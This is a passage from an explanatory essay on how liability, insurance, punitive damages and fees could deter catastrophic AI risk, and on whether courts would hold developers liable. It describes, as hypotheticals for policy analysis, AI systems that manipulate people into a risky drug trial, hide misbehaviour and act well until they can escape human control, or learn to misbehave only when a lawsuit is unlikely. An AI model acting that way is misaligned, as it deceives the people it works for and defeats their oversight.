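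Governments usually end up covering losses that nobody else can pay, which gives them a financial reason to make companies careful. Trout points out that this reason disappears for existential risks, because the government wouldn't survive to pay either.

### The prospect of rescue

Owners who expect the government to rescue their company stand to lose less than it is worth. If owners with $1 trillion at stake think there is a 50% chance of a rescue that leaves their shares intact, they act as if they had $500 billion to lose. In the example, this doubles the risk they accept, from 0.05% to 0.1%. If they think the chance is 90%, they act as if they had only $100 billion to lose.

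Trout calls this effect "charity hazard" and notes that the government can help in less obvious ways than a bailout. It might contain the damage with its own emergency services, pay relief to victims, or offer the industry contracts and cheap loans afterwards. Relief can save a solvent company money if it replaces claims that victims would have brought, but it makes no difference to owners whom those claims would have wiped out anyway. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that the companies relied on government services and funds, but the government gave away little in the end.

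OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) that he expected the government to become "the insurer of last resort" because AI would matter so much to the economy, but that he did not want it writing the company's insurance policies. Weeks later OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government backstop and then withdrew the remark. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported that Altman wrote that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. Storyboard18 reported that the White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout and said other companies would replace any that failed. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argued that no technology company is too big to fail. But a letter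 published by the Senate Banking Committee that month raised the fear that OpenAI was deliberately tying itself to the government and the economy to make a rescue unavoidable.

That dispute was about a company that runs out of money, but a company that had killed thousands of people would find it much harder to win public support for saving its shareholders. Trout observes that a bailout and a regulatory backlash are to some extent mutually exclusive. For one careless developer with healthy rivals, the prospect of rescue therefore probably weakens the threat of liability only slightly. It could weaken that threat much more if the same disaster ruined several developers at once and the country had come to depend on their models.

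### Whether preventing small accidents prevents large ones

Liability might still reduce the largest risks indirectly. A developer that fears lawsuits over ordinary accidents will take precautions against them, and some of those precautions may also prevent a catastrophe that it has little financial reason to worry about. Trout applies this reasoning to extinction, arguing that work to prevent smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

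Liability for smaller accidents could greatly reduce the chance of a catastrophe if the same precautions prevent both. Suppose the company with $100 billion to lose could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that accidents costing $10 billion each, which it can pay for, are 90 times as likely. If the same spending reduces both risks in proportion, the company acts as if the catastrophe would cost it $1 trillion, counting $100 billion for the catastrophe itself and $900 billion for the accidents. It spends $1.5 billion on precautions, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. If the accidents are only nine times as likely, the chance falls to 0.26%. If they require entirely separate precautions, it stays at 0.5%.

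Some precautions clearly help prevent both ordinary harms and catastrophes. Confining an AI agent to the computers it is supposed to use could prevent both a break-in at one company and an attack on a national power grid. Other work to prevent ordinary harms does much less to prevent catastrophes. Trout discusses hallucination, in which a model presents invented claims as fact. Developers have strong commercial reasons to reduce it, because unreliable models are hard to sell for serious work. But a model that never invented anything could still help someone make a pathogen, and its accuracy might make it more useful for that.

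Trout argues that developers neglect rare catastrophes because preventing them gives no reliable advantage over rivals. As evidence, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority. When the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the combined share stayed the same, but fewer people chose "much more". This fits Trout's argument but is weak evidence for it, because changing the examples can shift answers for many reasons.

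Small accidents are a particularly poor guide to an AI system that hides what it is doing. Weil imagines a system that can't find enough volunteers for a risky drug trial and manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue, and the company reprograms the system or shuts it down. A system that understood its situation better might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. It would not cause the smaller accident, so nobody would have a reason to sue before then.

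Liability could even make such a danger harder to see. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that it might lead companies to eliminate "warning shots", the smaller harms that reveal a larger danger, without doing much to reduce that danger. A developer that trains a model until it stops misbehaving in ways that lead to lawsuits may have fixed the problem, or may only have taught the model to misbehave when a lawsuit is unlikely. Weil's proposal of punitive damages for near misses would therefore apply only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk.

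Warning shots would also have to be common. Weil calculates that if there were 1,000 warning shots for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages could address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If there were only ten, punitive damages probably wouldn't persuade developers to reduce the most extreme risks. Nobody knows the ratio for AI. It is probably higher for misuse, where many people try and most fail, than for an AI system that misbehaves only when it is likely to succeed. Weil doubts that liability would deter developers enough when a danger is unlikely to produce warning shots, and isn't sure that any politically viable policy would reduce such dangers much.

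## Proposals to make liability cover catastrophes

If a company's potential losses are too small to make it careful, the law could charge it for more of the risk it takes, or charge it sooner. Weil's plan, the most developed, combines strict liability, compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages after small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends a similar package, but with strict liability for only some AI harms. Other proposals would collect a fee before a developer trains a model, make rivals pay what a bankrupt developer cannot, or sell part of the risk to investors.

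### Strict liability

Under negligence, a victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil told AXRP that this will be hard while nobody knows how to build a safe system. Suppose OpenAI runs all the usual tests before releasing a model, and someone then bypasses its safeguards to run a huge online scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Under strict liability it would have to pay, so it would have a reason to invent better safeguards or delay the release until it had them. Van der Merwe and colleagues think negligence can push a company beyond what regulators require, but their example is a company that falls behind standards its industry already follows.

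Strict liability also removes one reason for companies to avoid testing, because plaintiffs don't have to prove fault and so don't need a worrying test result as evidence of it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain risks partly for this reason. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability on frontier developers and void any contract that made someone else cover their losses.

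The usual objection to these proposals is that developers would hold back models whose benefits to other people outweigh the danger. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that governments can pay for those benefits directly through grants, tax credits and prizes. Excusing companies from paying for harm is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it gives the most help to the developers who impose the most risk. Weil's reply seems sound in principle, but it depends on governments getting the subsidies roughly right.

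Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it made insurance against injury much more expensive without improving safety enough to compensate. This objection seems stronger for everyday injuries, for which people can often buy their own insurance, than for catastrophes that no household policy would cover.

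Strict liability doesn't change the limit on what a company can lose, and by itself it could make a catastrophe more likely. In the running example, a company with $400 billion to lose spent the full $1.5 billion on care under a well-judged negligence rule, but only $1.04 billion under strict liability. Weil's plan therefore depends heavily on its other two parts.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil proposes that a regulator estimate the worst harm a model could do and require the developer to be able to pay for it. The developer could release the model only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford, or if investors gave it enough capital to do without one. The release would then also depend on insurers or investors, who are more cautious than an optimistic founder. The developer would also pay for the risk as soon as it released the model, instead of after a lawsuit that might be years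 away.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) presents insurance as an alternative to the private certification that Ball and others favour. A certifier that depends on developers for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, whereas an insurer that is too lenient has to pay claims. Weil's precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they needed to know whether electrical equipment would burn down the buildings they covered.

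Insurers would have no history of AI catastrophes, but Weil notes that they covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses. Insurers could base AI developers' premiums on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the model was released. They would reassess the risk whenever a developer began a new training run or decided to let anyone download the model. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more, giving them a reason to make those systems easier to inspect.

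How much compulsory insurance reduces risk depends heavily on the amount of cover required. Weil told AXRP that the largest policies then available were around $10 billion, although the original proposal assumed a limit of $1 trillion. Suppose a company with $100 billion to lose could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, and its insurer could see exactly how careful it was. Requiring the company to buy $10 billion of cover would reduce the risk only from 0.5% to about 0.45%, while requiring $900 billion would reduce it to 0.05%. Weil would start with a low requirement and raise it as companies showed they could get more cover. A separate post also titled *Foom Liability* proposes $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious developers.

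Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for the accident. According to Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers and encouraging customers to hide information. Trout proposes requiring insurance only for the catastrophic risks that policies usually exclude. A few major developers would buy this cover from one specialised insurer, ideally one they owned together, and none could meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Having a single insurer would stop developers from shopping around for the one that scrutinised them least.

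Insurance still depends on someone being liable. The California government's expert group on frontier AI suggested in a draft report that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, replied that insurance probably wouldn't work without liability. A developer's insurer seems to have little reason to care about harm for which the developer owes nothing.

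Weil also concedes that insurance would do little about the most extreme risks. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore make insurers publish their assessments of those risks and hold them liable for false ones.

### Punitive damages for near misses

For harms too large to insure, Weil would charge companies after smaller accidents. In the example of the AI system that tricks people into a dangerous drug trial, suppose that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is

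0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. The developer would pay $2.01 billion in all, although the accident itself did only $10 million of harm. Weil suggests putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, so that a few victims wouldn't collect money meant to reflect a danger to everyone.

Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's share is

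S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for. CP is the harm to this plaintiff, and CT is the total expected harm from incidents small enough to pay for. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if halving the chance of the injury also halves the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it cuts that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of EP across all the incidents small enough to pay for.

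Suppose the system also made careless errors in patients' bills, and the deception and the billing errors each did $5 million of harm. If the EP were 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the errors, about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion would go to the people the system deceived and $0.33 billion to those it billed wrongly. This weighting puts more of the penalty on the failure more closely related to the catastrophe. Without it, a developer might spend heavily on preventing billing errors and be no less likely to cause a disaster.

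#### If companies suppress the warning signs

A developer could try to prevent the small accidents while leaving the large danger in place. The formula partly guards against this. If the developer halved the number of injured participants without reducing the risk of catastrophe, each remaining victim would receive $40 million and punitive damages would still total $2 billion. But if the developer prevented every small accident, no one would sue and it would pay nothing, even though the risk of catastrophe remained.

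The protection also depends on how juries measure CT. Weil defines it as the expected harm, but then suggests that a jury could count the harm the system actually did, since the developer would withdraw it after such a failure. That works only if the accident was almost certain to happen. If it had a one-in-ten chance at release, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for taking a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $20 billion to correct this. Under this method, any step that made accidents rarer would reduce the developer's expected penalty, even if it did not make a catastrophe less likely.

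The award needed after each near miss is the harm from a catastrophe divided by the number of near misses expected per catastrophe. In the table, extinction counts as $80,000 trillion of harm, or $10 million per life.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Award needed if the catastrophe costs $1 trillion | Award needed if the catastrophe is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 billion | $8,000 trillion |
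| 500 | $2 billion | $160 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $80 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | $1 million | $80 billion |

A developer could pay punitive damages for a near miss that risked a trillion-dollar catastrophe, even if near misses were fairly rare. If the risk were extinction, the developer could pay only if there were something like a million near misses for each catastrophe. Punitive damages are therefore a plausible remedy for large disasters but a much weaker one for extinction, the danger that many of their proponents worry about most.

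Weil sees no strong reason to expect near misses to be rare or unrelated to the larger danger, and told AXRP that the plan might need only a few of them. Developers would be careful as long as they expected to be sued after a near miss. Even if one system was unlikely to fail in a small way, a slightly different version might, and the developer could seldom be sure which it had built.

#### Whether juries could do the sum

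Nobody knows the value of N. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the deaths of a million people add $1 billion to N and extinction adds $80 billion. If the jury put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred million, extinction would add only $0.8 billion, and expert witnesses' estimates could differ by far more than this factor of 100.

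Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least makes it after seeing how a system failed. Juries needn't be accurate, because if they overestimate as often as they underestimate, a developer will still expect to pay about the right amount.

But this is true only if the company can pay the high awards. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion. A company with $100 billion to lose can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay only $60 billion. Trout adds that a company may learn little from such a noisy penalty about what to fix, and might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work.

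The value of N is also supposed to reflect what the developer knew, or should have known, when it released the system. An alarming test result would raise the award, so developers would again have some of the reluctance to test that strict liability removes. A jury could judge a developer that didn't test its system by what it should have known, but the jury would have to work out what the tests would have found.

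The law would also have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness and allow awards as large as 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks courts probably won't make these changes, so he looks mainly to legislatures, though he admits that when legislatures have changed tort law, they have almost always limited liability. In nearly every American state, damages for a death also exclude the value of the life to the person who died. Applied literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. Weil doubts that any court would go that far, but he would still change the rule by statute.

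#### Hanson's earlier version

Robin Hanson proposed a scheme of this kind before Weil. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly until nobody can control it. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson combines strict liability and compulsory insurance with damages of

D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers chosen in advance, and N here is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The signs include poor monitoring by the owner and an attempt by the system to escape its owner's control.

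Suppose M is $1 million, and the drug-trial system did $10 million of harm with three of the signs present. The developer owes $297 million if F is 3 and $11 billion if F is 10. Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil finds this one fairly arbitrary. It treats every sign as equally important, and some signs are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide whether a system was "self-improving" enough to count. Weil would be happy with a simpler formula if someone found one that tracked the risk well.

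### A fee before training

Trout would charge developers in advance rather than wait for an accident. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on how likely various disasters are and how much harm they would do. Because developers would pay before anything goes wrong, the fee could reflect even the risk of extinction, after which no one could collect damages.

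In the running example, a company that takes no care has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so its fee is $10 billion. If it spends $1.5 billion on care, the chance falls to 0.05% and the fee to $0.5 billion. A company that pays for both the care and the fee would choose the right level of care, no matter how little money it had to lose in a disaster.

To set the fee, a government agency would estimate the harm from each disaster and regularly survey experts, including the developers themselves, on the probabilities. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict what the others will say. They earn a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

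A hypothetical survey shows why experts do best to answer honestly if they expect most of the others to do so. Each expert says whether they think a certain disaster is likely and predicts how many will say yes. People tend to treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so those who think the disaster is likely predict that 35% will say yes, while the rest predict 15%. An expert who thinks it is likely therefore expects 35% to say yes but expects the average prediction to be only about 22%, because most colleagues will have predicted 15%. So that expert should expect "yes" to be more common than predicted and to earn a bonus. An expert who thinks the disaster is unlikely expects 85% to say no and the average prediction of "no" to be about 82%, so "no" looks like the better answer.

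Developers have a reason to lie, because a lower estimate of the danger means a lower fee. Trout would make the bonus very large, or ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, so that playing down the danger would help only its rivals. Most respondents would be independent experts. Developers could still agree to lie together, so Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. Developers also couldn't survey the experts privately just before the official survey, since that would show them which answers were likely to be common.

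The method rewards honest answers, but honest experts can still be wrong. Weil told AXRP that taxes on AI face a related problem, because nobody can yet tell how dangerous a system is before its release. A tax based on a model's size would also charge careful and careless developers the same amount for models of the same size. Trout similarly criticises the old fees for nuclear plants, which depended on a plant's maximum power and gave the operator no reward for running it safely.

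Trout's own fee could have this fault if it depended only on computing power and an industry-wide estimate of the danger. The company in the example would then save nothing by spending $1.5 billion on care, although the fee might lead it to train a smaller model. Trout mentions individual fees, which would solve the problem if outside experts knew enough about each developer's precautions. Much of that information is currently inside the companies.

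Trout would spend the fees on safety research that every developer could use. Weil agrees that liability alone won't supply such research. The government would add money to projects that several developers supported. Under the usual formula, called quadratic financing, a project that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets $16 million in total, while one that receives $4 million from a single developer gets nothing extra. Developers would have to put in some of their own money to show which research they thought useful.

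### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't fully pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should pay the remainder. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, in which the surviving insurers cover claims against one that fails. The proposal would leave more money for victims and give each developer a reason to care how its rivals behave.

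The developer that caused the catastrophe would still lose no more than everything it had, so only pressure from its rivals could make it take more care. Suppose there are five developers, each with $400 billion to lose and each able to cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. Under strict liability alone, each would spend about $1.04 billion on care. Under the proposal, if one of them caused a catastrophe, the other four would owe $150 billion each.

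If that developer raised its spending to $1.5 billion, it would bear a net cost of about $160 million but save the other four $450 million in expected payments. The other four would therefore gain by paying it to be more careful, or by agreeing with it on a common standard. Friedman expects developers to share safety tools, accept outside audits and perhaps set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Developers might need an antitrust exemption to make such agreements safely.

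Friedman wants riskier companies to pay a larger share, but suggests estimating risk from figures such as computing power and revenue, which mostly measure size. A developer couldn't reduce its share by installing better safeguards, so a joint insurer that could inspect those safeguards would probably do more for safety than Friedman's formula.

One objection is that companies will be less careful if their rivals share the cost. Friedman's main answer is that nobody else pays until the responsible company has exhausted its own money. But Friedman considers exceptions, for example to keep a developer in business if it is close to a safety breakthrough. A developer that hoped to qualify would have less to fear from a catastrophe, just as if it expected a government rescue. Friedman would offset this by treating the rivals' payments as loans and denying the rescued company government grants.

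Even together, the developers couldn't pay for the largest disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The five companies in the example have $2 trillion between them, and would have less if investors sold every AI company's shares after a catastrophe. If they cooperated perfectly, they would reduce the risk of a $16 trillion disaster to a fifth of what each would accept alone, but the risk would still be eight times too high. The scheme also works only if courts find someone liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

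### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers, whose potential losses are too large and uncertain for ordinary insurers.

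A developer would pay interest at a base rate plus a surcharge set by an independent score of its safety practices. The fund could pay out after a court judgment, which would be accurate but slow, or after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources without permission. It could also pay out once total AI losses across the industry passed a threshold. This would avoid disputes over blame, but a careless developer would share the cost of its failures with the others.

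The article estimates that investors would want a return of 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. The article suggests the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 0.5% of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe. A developer paying $10 million a year would also have little reason to spend hundreds of millions on precautions just to lower its surcharge.

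Investors may also be wary, because an AI catastrophe would probably cost them money just as their technology shares were falling. AI Frontiers argues that they could offset this risk by betting against those shares at the same time. It adds that even a failed sale would be informative, since it might mean that investors thought the danger was greater than developers admitted. A public price for the danger might be more useful than the money in the fund, though in such a small market the price could also reflect investors' dislike of unfamiliar investments.

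### Whether lawsuits should lead or support

Van der Merwe and colleagues give lawsuits a supporting role and would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. Besides the limit on what companies can pay, they point out that cases can take years or decades and that most end in settlements, which create no new law. Many victims may never learn that AI was involved. For example, someone whose bank password is stolen may not know that the thief used a model, or which company made it. The researchers also worry that the developers who most underestimate the danger will release the most, despite the threat of liability.

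Weil would make tort law the centre of AI policy and use other measures where it falls short. A legislature could set the rules for liability in advance, so developers wouldn't have to wait for courts to work them out. Compulsory insurance would restrain developers who underestimate the danger. Regulators would have to decide what makes a model safe before anyone had seen it fail, and they know less about the technology than the companies do. They can require known precautions, but Weil thinks they are poorly placed to make companies discover new ones.

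Van der Merwe and colleagues disagree with Weil less than it seems. They would consider strict liability for some risks and think compulsory insurance could help. Weil accepts some safety rules, as long as following them doesn't protect a company from lawsuits, and wants direct government help against hacking by foreign states. Weil also sees a case for regulating the release of models that anyone can download. Such a release might help a rival catch up and push a third company to rush out something dangerous, and no court would hold the original developer liable for that.

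They differ most over how to handle dangers that neither regulators nor developers yet understand. Weil's case is stronger where developers can find precautions that regulators don't know about, and where small failures give courts a chance to punish developers for the risks they took. It is weaker where the first serious failure could be the catastrophe. Weil accepts this and writes that if smaller failures are unlikely to come first, society may need a regulator that approves advanced models before release, as the American drug regulator does with medicines.

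## Whether courts would make a developer pay

A developer has to pay only if the victims win a lawsuit or have a strong enough case to force a settlement, though most of the calculations so far assume that it pays whenever its model causes harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law in 2024 on companies that build general-purpose models. They think a developer could plausibly be liable if carelessness let a dangerous program escape from a test, if a released model did damage its user never intended, or if weak safeguards let a criminal misuse it. Misuse is the hardest case for the victims, because the harm comes through a criminal's actions and not directly from the company's.

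### A cyberattack in court

Suppose an attacker gets past a model's safeguards and uses the model to write a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The worm wrecks a regional power company's control systems, causing a two-week blackout. Patients die when hospital generators fail, equipment burns out, and hundreds of thousands of businesses lose sales. The attacker lives abroad and has no money worth pursuing, so the victims sue the developer for releasing the model with poor safeguards.

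A court might deny these victims compensation, even though the developer's general duty of care would seem to cover them. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they find "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. New York's highest court did this after the 1977 blackout of New York City. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a tenant had fallen on dark stairs, where the lighting was on his landlord's electricity account. The court held that the electricity company owed him no duty, although a jury in another case had already found it grossly negligent. The judges feared liability to millions of people. An AI developer could make the same argument, which would be stronger the more people its model had hurt.

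To show breach, the victims have to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and they may treat the violation of a safety statute as conclusive. A developer that skipped tests its rivals routinely run would therefore be vulnerable to a negligence claim, while one that ran all the usual tests would be much less vulnerable, for the reasons Weil gives. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, points out that courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself, for example when an autonomous car runs a red light. That inference is weaker when someone gets past an AI model's safeguards, because a clever attack can succeed even if the developer was careful.

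To prove causation, victims must show that the attacker used the developer's model and that reasonable safeguards would have stopped the attack. They may be able to prove the first from the developer's own records, but they need some reason to suspect that developer before a court will order it to hand them over. The effect of better safeguards is harder to prove. Civil courts require a claim to be more likely true than not, so victims recover in full if better safeguards would have stopped 60% of such attackers but get nothing if the figure is 40%, even though the developer's carelessness in that case made these attacks two-thirds more common.

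The developer will also argue that the attacker would have used another model, perhaps one that anybody can download and strip of its safeguards. This argument gets stronger as rivals' models catch up. If courts accepted it from every developer, none would be liable for a danger they had all helped to create.

Lawyers call the attacker's crime an intervening cause. Under the modern approach, it protects the developer only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which is hard to argue when the companies have publicly warned about cyberattacks. But van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as a pliable idea, and some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable shootings because they thought such lawsuits were socially undesirable. States could disagree about AI developers' liability, as they have about gun makers'. Congress could also shield AI developers, as it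 shielded gun makers and dealers in 2005 from lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

Even a successful claim may recover only part of the loss. In many states, a defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. If the jury assigns 80% of the blame to the attacker, the developer owes 20% of the damages and the victims collect nothing for the rest. Most businesses whose only loss was sales will recover nothing, and courts disagree about whether wiped data counts as damaged property.

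This claim seems most likely to fail on causation, because the victims would have to prove that reasonable safeguards would have stopped this attacker. If the developer kept the attacker's prompts, the victims would have an unusual advantage, since experts could rerun those prompts on a better-protected version of the model and see whether it refused. The developer would answer that a determined attacker would have tried different prompts, and a jury might well agree.

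The case against the developer would be much easier if the model had broken out of the developer's own test and attacked the power company by itself. There would be no criminal to blame, and only the developer could have prevented the escape.

### Strict liability without a new law

Without new legislation, courts could avoid the dispute about breach by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts would consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is.

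Only a few companies train frontier models, and the possible harm is unusually large, which favours strict liability. Other factors are less clear. Whether the activity counts as common depends on how a court describes it, because "using AI" is extremely common but "training a frontier model" is rare. Care can't remove the danger if nobody knows how to make these models safe, but developers will say that their safeguards already remove much of it. Calo says in the Axios article that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on a technology they consider useful.

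Courts also usually decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects they have already sold. This affects some AI models more than others. During training and testing, a model stays on computers the developer controls. When customers use it over the internet, it still runs on those computers or on rented ones, and no customer takes possession of it. A model that anyone can download is much closer to an object that has been sold. Strict liability therefore looks most plausible for accidents during testing and least plausible for downloadable models, even though the developer can't recall a model once people have copied it.

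An attacker's involvement would not necessarily defeat such a claim. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storage site to hide their burglary, and Alaska's supreme court still held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable for the damage. Victims of an AI-assisted attack could argue that misuse is one of the main dangers of a powerful model, just as an explosion is the main danger of storing explosives.

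Courts are generally reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities, so the victims probably couldn't count on it. But when judges change a rule, they usually apply the new rule to the case in front of them. A developer that releases a model under today's law could therefore be held strictly liable after a disaster, and a cautious developer would give that possibility some weight.

### Harm that is hard to sue over

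Victims of a blackout can at least point to an obvious injury and a date. Suppose criminals use a model to steal $40 each from ten million people. The losses total $400 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $40. A class action, in which one case covers a whole group, could solve this if the claims have enough in common, but that is hard to show when the victims fell for thousands of different scams in different places.

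Some harms give nobody grounds to sue. Weil writes that no one would have a claim over AI systems that interfered in an election or spread misinformation, although he is sceptical that those risks are large. Van der Merwe and colleagues take these risks more seriously and see them as a reason for regulation.

Delay helps the developer too. Victims may miss the deadline for suing, witnesses forget, and the managers who saved money on safety may have left. Even a certain payment deters less if it is years away. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year treats a $1 billion judgment due in ten years as a cost of about $390 million today. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sorts risks by how complex they are and how long a response takes. It finds that private insurance works best for simple harms with quick responses and worst for slow, complex damage, such as environmental decline.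 Some AI harms could be of that slow, complex kind.

Several companies may also have contributed to the same harm. An attacker might plan with one model and write code with another, or a business might build an agent on an open model and run it in another company's data centre. Tort law has some experience with this. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken, though she couldn't identify which company had made it. Each company was liable in proportion to its share of the market. Dividing liability this way worked because the companies sold essentially the same drug. AI models differ in their safeguards, so a careful developer would object to paying at the same rate as a careless one.

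Making a developer pay is even harder when the harm occurs in another country. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia whose medical chatbot, built on an American model, gives people bad advice. A local court has jurisdiction over the company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes anything. Weil points out that a judgment against a foreign developer may be worth little if the developer has few assets in the country where people were hurt, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

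#### What contracts can change

A developer's terms of service can cap what it owes its customers, send disputes to private arbitration and rule out class actions. These terms could block many claims by businesses that use the model, but they don't bind people who never agreed to them, so they wouldn't protect the developer from claims by the dead patients' families.

Contracts can also move the cost to another company. A developer might require a small software firm to indemnify it, which means repaying whatever the developer has to pay because of the firm's product. A firm with $200 million could cover the whole cost of a $100 million accident, but only 0.2% of the cost of a $100 billion disaster. Indemnities therefore weaken the incentive to prevent ordinary accidents more than the incentive to prevent disasters, and some of those ordinary accidents might have served as a warning.

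The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would ban forced arbitration and liability waivers, allow class actions, and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. The institute's second model bill, on product liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026), would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. It would also allow a court to hold developers, distributors and the businesses that deploy a model jointly liable, so victims could collect their full damages from whichever company could pay.

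### How a low chance of paying shrinks the incentive

These obstacles multiply. Suppose there is an 80% chance that victims trace an attack to the right model and persuade the court that its developer owed them a duty. If so, they have a 50% chance of proving breach, and if they prove it, a 50% chance of proving causation. The chance that the developer pays is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2,

or one in five. For an accident that does $10 billion of harm, the company expects to pay $2 billion, which is 80% less than the harm. Settlements don't change this much, because a claim with a 20% chance of winning $10 billion is worth roughly $2 billion to settle.

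In the running example, a catastrophe does $1 trillion of harm. The table shows the risk a company would accept if it could lose money only in court and if being careful didn't change its chance of losing a case.

| Most the company could lose ($ billion) | Risk if it always pays | Risk if it pays one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| 400 | 0.125% | 0.63% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1% |

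The company with $100 billion to lose now spends nothing on care, because it expects a catastrophe to cost it only $20 billion. Real companies would have more reason to take care than these figures reflect, because they also want to survive.

The chance of being sued successfully also matters under a negligence rule. If a careless developer has only a one-in-five chance of paying, even the company with $1 trillion to lose would do better ignoring the correct standard. Meeting the standard costs $1.5 billion, while spending about $0.7 billion and risking a lawsuit has an expected cost of about $1.2 billion. The company would comply only if a careless developer had at least a 37% chance of paying.

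Shavell's remedy would mean multiplying damages by five. For the $10 billion accident, the award would be $50 billion, which a company with $100 billion could pay. For the $1 trillion catastrophe, the award would have to be $5 trillion, which the company could not pay. Multiplying damages can therefore correct for victims who never win their case after an ordinary accident, but not after a catastrophe this large.

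Under the rule against recovering purely financial loss, victims can't claim for lost sales. If a catastrophe caused $1 trillion in losses and half were lost sales, the victims could still claim $500 billion. A company with $400 billion would lose everything with or without the rule. The rule therefore affects deterrence only when it reduces the damages below what the company could pay.

### The law in December 2026

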